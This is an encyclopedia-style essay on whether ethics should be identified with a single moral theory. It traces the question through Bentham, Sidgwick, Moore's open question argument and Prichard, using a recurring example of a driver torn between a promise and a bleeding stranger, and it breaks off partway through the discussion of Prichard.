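# Ethics and Ethical Theories: Should the Subject Be Identified with One System?

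## What it would mean to identify ethics with one theory

Ethics, or moral philosophy, is the inquiry into how to live and act, and into what is good, right and worth doing. People have pursued it since antiquity and have reached very different answers. Some of these answers are moral theories (or ethical theories), which are systematic sets of claims about which acts are right or what is good, and why. Probably the most familiar is utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Some utilitarians have treated their theory as the subject itself, so that to ask what is right is already to ask what would produce the most well-being. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of modern utilitarianism, defined moral words in roughly this way. Whether to identify ethics with a single theory is an old dispute, and much of it depends on what the identification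 means.

Philosophers usually divide ethics into three branches. Normative ethics, which includes moral theories, deals with general questions about which acts are right and what kind of life is good. Metaethics covers what words like "good" mean, whether there are moral facts, and how anyone could know them. Applied ethics deals with particular practical problems such as abortion, the treatment of animals, or business conduct.

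According to the encyclopedia article *Ethics*, philosophers invented the concept of normative ethics only early in the twentieth century, as a contrast to metaethics. From the 1930s to the 1960s, almost all mainstream English-speaking moral philosophers accepted a principle of moral neutrality, which held that findings about the meaning of moral words imply nothing about how to live. They relied on the then-dominant view that moral judgements mainly express attitudes or prescriptions and have no factual content. Critics weakened that view in the late 1950s and 1960s, which also weakened the separation between the two branches.

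Some writers also distinguish ethics from morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) describes morality, at its most minimal, as a set of norms that govern how people act towards each other and carry a special authority. Ethics is wider and includes the projects and attachments that make a life go well. On this usage, a theory could be right about every duty and still leave out much of ethics.

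### Four theories and one promise

Utilitarianism is one of four theories that come up often. In *Act utilitarianism*, Eggleston (2014) gives its standard form, on which an act is right exactly when nothing else the agent could have done would have led to more well-being overall. The well-being of every creature capable of it counts, at any place and time, and anything else counts only through its effects on well-being. Utilitarianism is one of the consequentialist theories, which all make rightness depend on how good the outcomes are but differ over what makes an outcome good.

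Kantian ethics descends from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804). According to *Kant's Moral Philosophy* (Johnson and Cureton, 2025), Kant justified all specific moral requirements by one principle of reason, the Categorical Imperative. One version forbids acting on a personal rule that the agent could not will as a universal law, and another forbids treating people merely as means.

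In the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if it violates principles that no one could reasonably reject. Virtue ethics starts from character, and on its usual account the right act is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances.

Suppose a driver has promised to take a friend to a job interview. On the way to pick up the friend, the driver finds a stranger who is bleeding badly and needs a lift to hospital. The driver doesn't have time to do both. Most people would say the driver should take the stranger. Ross (1930) used a similar case against the utilitarians of his day in *The Right and the Good*. In his version, someone breaks a trivial appointment with a friend to help the victims of an accident.

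A utilitarian agrees with the common verdict because the stranger stands to lose far more than the friend does. The promise matters only through the effects of breaking it, such as the friend's disappointment and a loss of trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Consequentialism*, the classic view holds that breaking a promise is wrong because of its future effects on people, and that the past promise has no weight of its own.

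Ross agreed with the verdict but rejected the explanation. He held that the driver has a duty to keep the promise simply because the driver made it, and also a duty to relieve distress, which in this situation is "more of a duty". His explanation does not depend on adding up benefits. A contractualist would instead compare individual objections one by one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes. The friend could object to a principle that lets drivers break promises in emergencies, but the stranger has a much stronger objection to a principle that forbids it, so a reasonable friend would withdraw the objection. A virtue ethicist would probably say that a kind and reliable person stops for the stranger and phones the friend.

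Kant's theory is the awkward case. Ross took Kant to hold that we may not break a promise to relieve distress. On that reading, the driver must leave the stranger to find other help. Sticker (2019), in *A Funeral March for Those Drowning in Shallow Ponds?*, accepts as the standard Kantian view that nobody may violate a "perfect" duty (a strict one, such as promise-keeping) to promote an end like other people's happiness. Sticker argues that distress is central to Kant's duty to help, but deliberately leaves promises out of the rescue cases in that argument. Pinheiro Walla (2015), in *Kant’s Moral Theory and Demandingness*, also denies that the duty to help ever overrides a perfect duty, and says only that in some circumstances the usual latitude about when and whom to help "shrinks away".

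A passage in Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* looks more accommodating. Kant writes that duties cannot conflict but grounds of obligation can, and that the stronger ground then prevails. The philosopher Mark White reads this as letting an urgent need override a strict duty. Cato Unbound's *Kant vs. White on Conflicts of Duty* (2016) replies that the losing ground was never a duty, only a rule the agent had adopted, and that a real duty such as truthfulness never gives way. So whether Kant would agree with the others that the driver should go to the hospital depends on a disputed reading of a few lines.

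Where the theories agree, their different reasons are easy to miss until the facts change. Suppose the stranger needs only a lift to the shops, and giving it would do very slightly more good in total than keeping the promise, even after counting every effect on trust. In Ross's example, keeping a promise produces 1,000 units of good for the person promised, and breaking it produces 1,001 for someone else. Ross thought it plain that the promise should be kept unless the gap were much larger, but a utilitarian has to break it for the one extra unit.

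Suppose a driver finds a stranger bleeding at the roadside, and a crowd of commuters would each have a slightly quicker journey if the driver left the stranger there. For a utilitarian, whether the driver should help depends on how many commuters there are. The number doesn't matter to a contractualist, who holds that many small complaints do not add up to outweigh one person's grave one.

### Three claims in one sentence

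"Ethics is utilitarianism" could be a claim about meaning, that words such as "right" and "ought" mean something like "productive of the greatest total well-being". Anyone who denied that right acts maximise well-being would then be making a mistake about language. The sentence could also be a claim about truth, that utilitarianism is the one complete and correct account of which acts are right and why. Or it could be a claim about method, that ethical inquiry consists in applying the theory, by estimating the effects of each option and picking the best. A Kantian or a contractualist could make the same three claims about their own theory. People often treat an argument for one of these claims as an argument for all three.

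The claim about truth does not depend on the claim about meaning. Chemists discovered that water is H2O even though the word "water" had never meant that, and a utilitarian can make the same kind of claim about rightness. Ross thought this was the only sensible way to have the argument, because nobody could plausibly maintain that "right" *means* "productive of" such and such. He asked instead whether some general feature makes right acts right, and he took the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, his main opponent in that chapter, to be answering the same question. The two disagreed about what makes the driver's act right, but neither thought the other was misusing the word "right".

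It is harder to accept the claim about meaning without the claim about truth, because if "right" means "maximises well-being", then it follows trivially that right acts maximise well-being. But utilitarianism is also meant to explain why taking the stranger to hospital is right. If the two phrases are synonyms, "it is right because it maximises well-being" explains about as much as "he is a bachelor because he is an unmarried man".

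Someone could also accept the definition as a report on English usage, still think that the friend had the better claim on the driver, and say so in other words. A definition of "right" does not settle which characters to admire or which projects are worth devoting a life to, so it cannot be a complete account of ethics in the wide sense.

The claim about method is even more clearly distinct from the claim about truth. A convinced utilitarian still faces ethical questions that applying the theory can't settle, because the answers determine what the theory is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. Three of them are that only actual consequences count rather than foreseeable ones, that pleasure is the only good, and that the total good matters rather than the average.

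Suppose the driver takes the stranger and a falling tree kills them both on the way. Utilitarians disagree about whether the act was right, and adding up its effects again will not settle the question, since they already agree on the effects. Utilitarianism also needs a justification, and anyone who argues for it is doing ethics before there is a theory to apply.

Conversely, people can adopt a theory's method without any view about whether the theory is true. A hospital board might decide to compare all its spending options by expected gain in well-being because members can check each other's calculations, even though some of them are Kantians and others have never thought about which moral theory is true. Recent proposals to treat moral theories as models, or deliberate simplifications like those used in science, make a similar attitude defensible for philosophers.

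### What the theories could be to one another

Philosophers who see ethical theories as competing accounts of one truth hold that at most one of them is correct. They usually hope for monism, the view that all moral requirements derive from a single basic principle or value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral theory notes that monism attracts theorists because a systematic account should be as simple as possible, but that accounts with several basic principles fit people's judgements about cases better.

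Each theory might instead be only part of the truth. The usual form of this idea is pluralism, the view that there are several basic principles or values, none reducible to the others, and Ross's treatment of the promise is an example. Another form is that different theories cover different parts of morality. Scanlon offers contractualism as an account of only one part, what we owe to one another, so a contractualist can consistently accept a different account of the rest.

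Someone who thinks of theories as tools would ask the driver or the hospital board to use utilitarian reasoning to identify the effects on everyone and contractualist reasoning to identify the strongest individual complaint, without believing that either theory is the final account of ethics. Others hold that ethics does not need theories. Anti-theorists such as Annette Baier argued that no system of rules captures morality, and particularists, who hold a related view, deny that moral thought and judgement depend on principles. The driver who stops for a bleeding stranger does seem to know enough without a theory, but a defender of theory would reply that someone can know what to do without knowing why it is right.

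### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

A criterion of rightness states the conditions under which an act is right, while a decision procedure is a method for agents to follow when deliberating. In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) argued that critics who rejected the theory because it was hard to apply in practice had failed to distinguish the two.

Eggleston collects critics' predictions of what would happen if people set common-sense morality aside and tried to maximise well-being in every decision. Decisions would take too long, and people would settle uncertain forecasts in their own favour. Plans would collapse because nobody could count on others to stick to them. Honesty, promise-keeping and friendship would wear away, and well-being would fall. Many utilitarians now accept all this but reply that it shows only that utilitarianism is a poor decision procedure. They hold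 that the best procedure for a given person is whichever one would in fact lead to the most well-being, which for most people is probably some version of common-sense morality.

Eggleston says that this procedure is not a set of rules of thumb for maximisers, like a shopper's rules for picking the tastiest tomato. The driver should care about keeping promises for its own sake and feel bad about letting the friend down, even when sure that going to the hospital is best. On this view, the driver does not calculate utilities at the roadside, but the utilitarian criterion still determines whether stopping was right.

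Other theories can use the distinction too. A virtue ethicist may hold that the right act is the one a virtuous person would do, but not expect anybody to deliberate by imagining virtuous people. Not everyone accepts so wide a gap between criterion and procedure. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, thought the function of moral principles was to guide action, and some consequentialists hold that the right act is *trying* to do the most good, so that whoever follows the procedure meets the criterion.

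The distinction between a criterion of right action and a procedure for making decisions both helps and weakens the case for identifying ethics with one theory. A common complaint against utilitarians is that decent people do not calculate before keeping their word to a friend. This counts against utilitarianism as a method, but a utilitarian who separates criterion from procedure can accept it and still hold that the theory is true. Most ethical thinking should then be in terms of loyalty, honesty and promises, with the theory in the background as the standard this thinking has to meet.

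Critics doubt that the position is stable. One objection is that it changes nothing that matters, because the criterion still gives the same verdicts. The driver who has learned to keep promises, and keeps this one despite the 1,001 units on offer, has still acted wrongly. Another objection, about publicity, goes back to the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. If people do better when they do not reason as utilitarians, the theory seems unfit to be the whole of a society's openly affirmed morality, and universal belief that ethics is utilitarianism might make a society worse off by the utilitarian standard.

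Hooker argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists have good reason to recommend a decision procedure in which rules dominate, but that doing so can be problematic if they deny rules any place in the criterion of rightness. Rule utilitarians avoid this problem by including rules in the criterion. For them, an act is right if the system of rules whose general acceptance would produce the most well-being permits it, so a promise counts for something even when breaking it would do slightly more good.

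## 1789 to 1903: Bentham defines ethics as utility, Sidgwick and Moore separate the two

### Bentham on the meaning of "ought"

Act and rule utilitarians disagree about the criterion of rightness, and both assume that a criterion could be mistaken. Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) came close to denying that the principle of utility could be mistaken. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he explained it as the principle that approves or disapproves of every action according to its tendency to increase or reduce the happiness of the people concerned. He then wrote that "ought", "right" and "wrong" have a meaning when interpreted through this principle, and that "when otherwise, they have none".

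Bentham's definition is looser than the utilitarianism of later textbooks. He says an action conforms to utility when it tends to increase the community's happiness more than to reduce it, so an action can conform without being the best one available. He wrote that one may always say such an action is right, or "at least that it is not a wrong action". That qualification blurs the line between a duty and a merely permissible act. The driver who has to choose between giving a promised lift and helping a bleeding stranger might do more good than harm either way, so a utilitarian who insists on taking the stranger to the hospital needs the stricter rule that only the option with the most happiness is right.

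In chapter 17 Bentham defined "ethics at large" as the art of directing people's actions so as to produce the greatest possible quantity of happiness for those whose interest is in view. He called it private ethics when people direct their own actions, and the art of government when they direct the actions of others. Few writers have identified ethics with one theory so literally, and the definition does not separate the claims about meaning, truth and method. It implies that someone who works out which promises to keep regardless of the effect on happiness is practising some other art, rather than doing ethics badly.

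Bentham did not think he could prove the principle of utility, or that he needed to. He argued that people use it to prove everything else, and that a chain of proofs has to start somewhere. He relied instead on two arguments about his opponents. One was that anyone who attacks the principle unknowingly takes his reasons from it, so those reasons show at most that somebody has misapplied it. Bentham compared such a critic to a man who wants to move the earth and must first find another earth to stand on.

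Bentham's other argument was a list of questions for anyone who wants to discard the principle of utility. Is the alternative a real principle, or only a way of reporting one's own feelings? If feelings are the standard, do one person's feelings bind everybody, which would be despotic, or only that person, which would leave as many standards as people and nothing to argue about? If the feelings have to rest on reflection, what should people reflect on? Anyone who answers "the usefulness of the act" has come back to utility. Anyone who accepts utility in part has to explain why they stop there. What motive could a person have for following some other principle?

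Bentham's claim that critics of the principle of utility borrow from it is true of some objections. Suppose a critic says that utilitarian officials would frame innocent people to calm a riot, and that the public would then live in fear of the courts. Fear is a kind of unhappiness, so Bentham could agree and tell the officials to recalculate. In Ross's example, though, breaking the promise still produces one more unit of good than keeping it after everything has been counted, so Bentham cannot answer Ross by correcting the calculation.

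Bentham's questions about feelings also apply to his own principle. In a note he described the principle of utility as "a sentiment of approbation", one that approves of an action's usefulness as the quality that *ought* to govern approval. He would have to explain why that sentiment should be the standard for everyone else. By his definition, to say that approval ought to follow utility is to say that happiness increases when it does. That is a factual claim that could be false, and many later utilitarians think people would be less happy if everyone judged every act by its utility.

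Suppose a critic of Bentham says that the driver ought to keep the promise although breaking it would produce more happiness. She has stipulated the facts, so she can't have miscalculated. If she uses "ought" in Bentham's sense, she has contradicted herself, like someone who says that a bachelor is married. If she uses it in another sense, then according to Bentham her sentence has no meaning, or at most expresses a feeling. Either way, she and Bentham do not disagree about a question that they both understand.

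Yet Bentham clearly believed that he had opponents, since he spent his second chapter attacking rival principles. One was asceticism, which approves of actions in so far as they reduce happiness. He would hardly have needed to rebut it if "one ought to reduce happiness" were a contradiction in terms. He also recalled that Alexander Wedderburn, a law officer of the Crown who later became Lord Chancellor, had called the principle of utility "a dangerous one". Bentham agreed that it was dangerous to governments that served a favoured few. The two men disagreed about whose happiness a government should serve, which they could not have settled by consulting the meanings of words.

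Perhaps Bentham was proposing a new meaning for the words more than reporting their existing one. Physicists gave "force" and "work" stricter meanings than they have in ordinary speech, and nobody calls that a mistake. But people need a reason to adopt a proposal, and the reason can't be that the words already have the proposed meaning.

### Sidgwick's several methods

Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900), a Cambridge philosopher, reached conclusions close to Bentham's but kept them out of his definition of ethics. *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874; seventh edition, Sidgwick, 1907) examines the different "methods of ethics", which he defined as rational procedures for determining what individuals ought to do or to aim at. He wrote that the aim of ethics is to systematise and free from error what most people already seem to know about right conduct. A utilitarian, a Kantian and an egoist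 could all accept this description of what they are doing.

Sidgwick also denied that anyone could define "ought", and he rejected the likely definitions in turn. Some people say that "right" describes only means to an end. But we also call ends right, such as the common good, and we ordinarily think it right to be just or truthful without asking what it leads to. Others say that "truth ought to be spoken" reports the speaker's approval of truthfulness. Someone who disapproved could then accurately say "truth ought not to be spoken", and two contradictory sentences would both state facts. Still others say that "ought" refers to penalties, but we judge that people ought to do many things that nobody will punish them for omitting. It cannot refer to God's penalties either, because when Christians say that it is right for God to punish sinners, they do not mean that God would be punished for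 failing to do so.

In a footnote to this discussion, Sidgwick noted that Bentham called the greatest happiness the "right and proper" end of human action, but elsewhere in the chapter seemed to use "right" to mean conducive to the general happiness. Together, the two passages make Bentham's fundamental principle the claim that aiming at general happiness is conducive to general happiness. Sidgwick remarked that this is not quite a tautology but "can hardly serve as the fundamental principle of a moral system", and he charitably concluded that Bentham could not have meant it.

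Ruling out definitions one at a time does not show that every possible definition fails. Sidgwick's case was that introspection finds nothing simpler inside the notion of "ought", which is a weaker kind of evidence. He thought the notion had probably developed out of some more primitive state of mind, but he saw no reason to treat that earlier state as a part of it.

Sidgwick identified the main methods of ethics by looking for ends that common sense seems ready to accept as ultimate. Much advice depends on a goal the listener may not have. A doctor's order to rise early is no use to a patient who prefers ease to health. Many people sacrifice everything to fame, but as far as he knew nobody had seriously maintained that fame is worth seeking for its own sake. That left happiness and the perfection of human nature. Happiness could be one's own or everybody's, and he thought it arbitrary to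 stop at one's family or nation. He took perfection to consist mostly of virtue, so he treated its pursuit as a special form of following moral rules.

He therefore had three methods. An egoist works out which action will bring the agent the most happiness. A utilitarian works out which will bring the most happiness overall. An intuitionist, in Sidgwick's sense, sees directly that certain kinds of action are right, such as keeping promises or telling the truth, without considering their further results. The driver could use all three methods on one journey, thinking first of the guilt that would follow from leaving the stranger, then of how much the stranger stands to lose, and then of the promise to the friend.

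Sidgwick thought that most people mix methods like this without noticing, while philosophers look for a single principle "at the risk of paradox". He used the mixture to explain why people keep asking "Why should I do what I see to be right?" after they have had an answer. Each answer comes from only one of their points of view, so they can ask again from another. But he assumed as a basic postulate of ethics that where two methods conflict, people must modify or reject one of them.

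A method is also different from the ultimate reason for using it. Some moralists believed that God gave people moral rules because the rules promote general happiness, and that people should obey them without calculating consequences. Their ultimate reason was utilitarian, but their method was intuitionist. According to Sidgwick, almost any method can be combined with almost any ultimate reason, given some assumption that is often plausible. His point resembles the later distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. The philosopher Jussi Suikkanen has recently revived Sidgwick's talk of methods.

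Sidgwick said in his first preface that he would explain and criticise all the methods "from a neutral position". He thought that moralists' wish to edify had held the subject back, and he wanted to bring to it the disinterested curiosity behind the great discoveries in physics. So he temporarily set aside the need to find the true method and asked what each would lead to if someone adopted it consistently. Sidgwick was drawn to all of them. He thought it ultimately reasonable to seek his own pleasure, intuitively judged some actions right, and accepted the general happiness as a paramount end, but he found it difficult to choose between these principles.

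Critics still read the book as an argument for utilitarianism. In the preface to the second edition (1877), Sidgwick complained that one reviewer had taken the chapters on intuitionism for hostile criticism from outside, and that another had thought his main aim was to suppress egoism. A third had written a whole pamphlet believing that he was trying to prove utilitarianism. Sidgwick protested that the common-sense morality he examined was his own "as much as it is any man's", and that he had been just as frank about the difficulties of calculating pleasures. He wrote that he was no more convinced that it is reasonable to aim at general happiness than that it is reasonable to aim at one's own.

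The critics had some excuse, since Sidgwick did prefer utilitarianism. In a short account of how his views had developed, which his editor Constance Jones printed in 1901, after his death, he wrote that he had started as a follower of John Stuart Mill, Bentham's most influential successor. He then noticed that Mill gave no reason why a person should sacrifice private happiness to the general happiness when the two conflict. Kant's principle of universal law seemed to him certainly true, but an egoist could accept it too, by agreeing that everyone else should also put themselves first. He concluded that utilitarianism has to rest on a basic moral intuition, and he described himself as "a Utilitarian again, but on an Intuitional basis". Even so, he described the subject in a way that let readers argue against utilitarianism.

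### Four tests for a self-evident principle

If ethics rests on intuitions, philosophers need a way to tell real ones from strong feelings. Sidgwick gave four conditions that a proposition must meet. Its terms must be clear and precise. It must still seem self-evident after careful reflection. It must be consistent with the other propositions one accepts as self-evident, because if two of them conflict, at least one needs correcting. And other people must not deny it. If someone else's judgement contradicts mine, and I have no more reason to suspect an error in theirs than in mine, comparing the two should leave me neutral for the moment.

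Sidgwick used etiquette to show why reflection is necessary. Well-brought-up people see what is polite as quickly as they see what is right, and they realise only when they think about it that custom ultimately determines what is polite. He suspected that something similar is true of parts of everyone's moral code, and that each of us notices it more easily in other people's.

Sidgwick argued that common-sense morality does badly on these tests. Nearly everyone agrees that people should keep their promises, but he found common sense doubtful about whether a promise binds when it was obtained by force or fraud, when circumstances have changed greatly, or when the person it was made to has died and can't release the promiser. It is also doubtful about promises that would harm the person they were made to, or place a disproportionate burden on the promiser. Making the rule precise loses some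 of the people who accepted the vague version, and with enough qualifications it no longer looks self-evident. Sidgwick found the same pattern in the rules about truthfulness, justice, gratitude and the rest. He thought these rules adequate for practical guidance but denied that they could serve as axioms.

This result depends on Sidgwick's wanting a rule that states exactly when a promise binds, with all its exceptions built in. Someone could hold instead that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, but that other considerations sometimes count for more. Ross later built his theory on this idea. On this view, the driver needs no list of exceptions for bleeding strangers. Sidgwick could have answered that such a rule is clear only because it leaves out how much a promise counts, which is what the driver needs to know. That is a fair complaint about the rule as a guide, but it doesn't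 show that the rule is false.

Three principles did pass, in Sidgwick's judgement:

- **Justice.** It cannot be right for A to treat B in a way that would be wrong for B to treat A merely because they are two different people. There has to be some difference in their natures or circumstances that makes the difference in treatment reasonable.
- **Prudence.** The mere fact that one moment comes before another is no reason to care more about it, so nobody should prefer a smaller present good to a greater future one, after allowing for uncertainty.
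- **Benevolence.** From the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's, and a rational being should aim at good generally. It follows that I ought not to prefer my own lesser good to the greater good of someone else.

Sidgwick found these principles as evident as the axiom that equals added to equals give equals, while "I ought to keep my promises" seemed to him to need justification. But the principles are too abstract to tell the driver where to go, and none mentions happiness. Sidgwick pointed out that the principle of prudence has no logical connection with the claim that pleasure is the only ultimate good, and he argued for that claim separately. Bentham derived utilitarianism from the meaning of a word, whereas Sidgwick needed an axiom about impartiality and a further claim about what is good. An opponent can understand either of these and still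 reject it.

Sidgwick concluded that the opposition between intuitionists and utilitarians was a misunderstanding, because the only clear intuitions he could find supported utilitarianism, and utilitarianism needed them. He also thought the quarrel was fairly recent. Earlier English moralists had appealed to the common good to support ordinary morality, and in his view nobody before William Paley and Bentham had offered utility as a method that should overrule traditional precepts.

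Scholars still disagree about what Sidgwick's case for utilitarianism rests on. Skelton (2010) reports in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* that John Rawls thought it rests on how well the theory fits and explains common-sense morality, whereas Peter Singer thinks it rests on the self-evident axioms.

### The conflict between duty and self-interest

Sidgwick found egoism harder to absorb into utilitarianism. His argument might persuade an egoist who claims that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, because from that point of view it is only one part of a larger good. But an egoist can instead claim only that his happiness is the reasonable end *for him*, and Sidgwick admitted that he couldn't prove such a person wrong. He wrote that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that each person is concerned with the quality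 of his own life in a way that he is not concerned with anyone else's.

Duty and self-interest usually agree, because people who do their duty avoid prison, keep their friends and sleep better. Sidgwick examined these legal, social and inner rewards and found that they don't make the two agree in every case. If the driver could save the stranger only by catching a disease that would ruin the rest of the driver's life, benevolence might require the rescue even though it would clearly be against the driver's own interest.

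A God who rewarded duty and punished its neglect would remove the conflict between duty and self-interest, since doing right would then always be in a person's interest. Sidgwick looked for an intuition that this is so but found only a wish that it were, and he noted that many human wishes go unfulfilled. Without some such link, he thought, we must admit "an ultimate and fundamental contradiction" in our intuitions about reasonable conduct. He did not recommend giving up morality, but he thought that in the rarer cases where duty and interest clash, reason could not decide between them and the stronger feelings would. He called this conflict the dualism of practical reason. The first edition of the book ended with the words "inevitable failure". He cut them from the second edition, although he never resolved the conflict.

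By Sidgwick's own consistency test, when intuitions conflict, at least one of them is mistaken. Here the axiom of benevolence conflicts with the claim that it is irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness to any other end. That claim is stronger than the axiom of prudence, which compares present and future and which a perfectly unselfish person could accept. Sidgwick held the stronger claim and believed that common sense supports it, but a critic could reject it and keep all three axioms.

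In *Three Methods and a Dualism*, Skorupski asks why Sidgwick's three methods leave only a dualism. They do because Sidgwick had already merged intuitionism into utilitarianism when he decided that promises and truthfulness had no standing of their own. If promises and truthfulness do have such standing, the driver could have three or more kinds of conflicting reasons.

Even on Sidgwick's terms, utilitarianism could not be the whole of ethics. He defined ethics as the study of what individuals ought to do, and he found two answers that he could neither reconcile nor give up.

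### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore (1873–1958), who had attended Sidgwick's lectures at Cambridge, developed Sidgwick's remarks about "ought" into a general argument about "good". Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, described ethics as "the general enquiry into what is good". He thought that philosophers who limited the subject to conduct had skipped an earlier question, since things other than conduct can be good and we need to know what all good things have in common.

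Moore distinguished three meanings of the question "What is good?" The first calls for a particular answer, such as the name of a good school for someone's son. Ethics doesn't supply these answers, because there are too many particular things in the world for any science to cover. The second meaning concerns what kinds of thing are good, and "pleasure alone is good" is an answer of this sort. The third concerns how to define "good" itself. Moore thought that philosophers had confused the last two questions, and that this had made their theories look much better supported than they were.

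Moore took a definition to be an analysis of a thing into its parts. We can define a horse by listing its legs, head, heart and so on and describing how they fit together, but we can't define yellow, because it has no parts. Physicists can tell us which vibrations of light make us see yellow, but those vibrations are not what we mean by "yellow", and people knew the colour long before anyone knew about them. Moore held that good is simple in the same way. All good things might share some other property, just as all yellow things affect light in a certain way, but naming that property does not define "good". He called the mistake of thinking that it does the naturalistic fallacy.

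His main argument for this has become known as the open question argument. It can be set out in steps.

1. Suppose that "good" means some complex thing, for instance "what we desire to desire".
2. Then the question "Is it good to desire to desire A?" should mean the same as "Is the desire to desire A one of the things that we desire to desire?"
3. Anyone who thinks about it can tell that the questions differ. We understand very well what it is to doubt whether the things we desire to desire are good, and we have nothing so complicated in mind when we ask.
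4. So "good" does not mean "what we desire to desire". Moore thought that the experiment would come out the same way for every definition.
5. "Good" is not meaningless either, since everyone understands the question "Is this good?"
6. The remaining possibility is that "good" stands for something simple that nobody can define.

The argument is easy to apply to Bentham. If "right" means "conducive to the general happiness", then asking "Is it right to do what is conducive to the general happiness?" should be as pointless as asking whether bachelors are unmarried. But people have argued about it for centuries, utilitarians as hard as anyone.

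Moore also argued from disagreement. One philosopher says that good is pleasure, another that good is the object of desire, and each tries to refute the other. If each is stating a definition, they have nothing to disagree about. Moore compared them to two men, one who defines a triangle as a circle and another who defines it as a straight line and offers as proof that a straight line is not a circle. If the philosophers are only reporting how most people use the word, they give us no reason to act, since "Do this, because people use a certain word for it" is absurd as moral advice. Bentham had this difficulty with his ascetic opponents.

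Moore took up Sidgwick's footnote and was less charitable to Bentham. He conceded that defining "right" as "conducive to the general happiness" could be harmless, since we often call an action right when it is a means to something good. If Bentham had first established that general happiness is the good, he could have gone on to call whatever promotes it right. But Bentham also called general happiness the right *end*, so the word no longer applied only to means. The definition then seems to prove the principle that Bentham meant as the foundation of morals, but only by turning it into a claim about what a word means. In Moore's view, Bentham should have argued for the principle first and derived the definition from it.

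Moore did not mention that the two passages come from different periods. Bentham printed the chapter, including the claim that "right" has no meaning apart from utility, in 1780, and added the note about the "right and proper" end in July 1822. The gap might excuse a slip, but Bentham kept both passages in the 1823 edition.

The principle that the greatest happiness is the proper end of action "may be true all the same", Moore wrote, and Sidgwick had held it without committing the fallacy. Moore objected to Bentham's reasons for it. He suggested that if Bentham had noticed the mistake, he would have had to look for other arguments and might not have found any that satisfied him. Moore also thought that starting from a definition makes people worse at ethics, because they expect goodness to be a single property and answer critics by saying that the meaning of the word decides the matter. He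 rejected the reply that a careful person would look around just as widely before choosing a definition, because he thought someone who begins without one has a more open mind about what might be good.

### Replies to Moore

The American philosopher William Frankena argued in an influential 1939 reply, *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, that the supposed fallacy is not an error of logic. Moore accused his opponents of confusing two properties, such as goodness and pleasantness. But a hedonist who defines "good" as "pleasant" believes that these are two names for one property, and if the hedonist is right, there is no confusion. Moore therefore can't use the charge to refute the definition, because the charge is justified only if the definition is false. If each side can only look inward and report what it finds, Moore will say that the hedonist fails to notice a property, and the hedonist will say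 that Moore imagines one.

Frankena's reply seems correct, which leaves Moore's case resting entirely on the open question argument. That argument has weaknesses too. People can use the word "circle" correctly and still have to think before they agree that a circle is the set of points in a plane at an equal distance from one point. If a correct definition can be informative in this way, a question can feel open even when the definition is true. A defender of Moore can answer that the feeling goes away for "circle" once people have thought about it. For "good", it has persisted through more than a century of reflection by people trying hard to get rid of it. This is decent evidence against the definitions proposed so far, but it doesn't prove that no definition could succeed.

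A more serious problem is that "good" and "pleasant" could differ in meaning and still refer to one property, as "water" and "H2O" do. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam worked out this point about scientific terms in the 1970s. In the 1980s, philosophers including Richard Boyd and Nicholas Sturgeon applied it to ethics, arguing that goodness could be a natural property that people discover by inquiry. A utilitarian can likewise say that "right" and "maximises well-being" differ in meaning but refer to one property.

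In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a thought experiment to challenge the view that a moral word refers to whatever property regulates its use. They imagined a planet like Earth except that its people's use of "right" follows a different property from ours. Our use might follow what maximises well-being, for example, and theirs respect for certain strict rules. If "right" worked like "water", the two peoples would be talking about different things and would have no quarrel. But it seems that they would disagree about how to act, which counts against the view. The example shows that any account of moral language must allow people with different theories to contradict each other, which Bentham's definition failed to do. It does not show that rightness and maximising well-being are different properties.

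So the argument from openness is good evidence against identifying ethics with utilitarianism by definition. It doesn't settle whether utilitarianism is the true ethical theory, and a utilitarian who claims that it is has to give reasons an opponent can weigh, as Sidgwick tried to do.

Moore thought that "good" was indefinable, but he defined "right" in terms of it, which is the kind of definition he attacked. According to Moore, to say that an action is absolutely right or obligatory is "obviously" to say that the world will contain more good or less evil if somebody takes it than if they do anything else. This makes consequentialism true by definition, though not utilitarianism, because Moore believed that many things besides pleasure are good in themselves, among them the awareness of beautiful objects. The definition also fails his own test, because people understand the question "Is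 it always right to do what produces the most good?" and answer it differently. Ross, with his 1,001 units, answered no. By the time he published *Ethics* in 1912, Moore had given up the definition and was defending the same view as a substantive claim about which acts are right.

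## 1912 to 1932: Ross and Dewey argue for several independent principles

### Prichard on the demand for proof

In 1912 Moore still held that one principle covers every right act. In January of that year, H. A. Prichard (1871–1947) published *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), in which he questioned whether a duty needs any principle behind it. Prichard taught philosophy at Oxford, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Harold Arthur Prichard*, he had first studied mathematics. He thought that people recognise a duty as directly as they recognise that a three-sided figure must have three angles.

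Prichard began with the doubt that leads people to moral philosophy. Someone who has always paid debts and kept promises notices how much they give up by doing so, wonders whether there is any real reason to go on, and asks for a proof. Prichard held that philosophers had been trying to supply one since Plato, and that they could give only two kinds of answer.

One answer is that doing our duty will make us happy. Prichard replied that this could at most make a person *want* to do the act. If someone persuades the driver that helping the bleeding stranger will feel wonderful, the driver loses any reluctance but still has not learned that helping is a duty.

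The other answer is that something about the act is good. If the good thing is a result of the act, the proof needs a further premise, that whatever is good ought to exist. Prichard rejected this premise because he thought "ought" applies only to actions. He also thought the answer misdescribes why we feel obligated. When we ask ourselves whether we feel bound to pay a debt because payment would increase the creditor's comfort, we answer at once that this isn't the reason.

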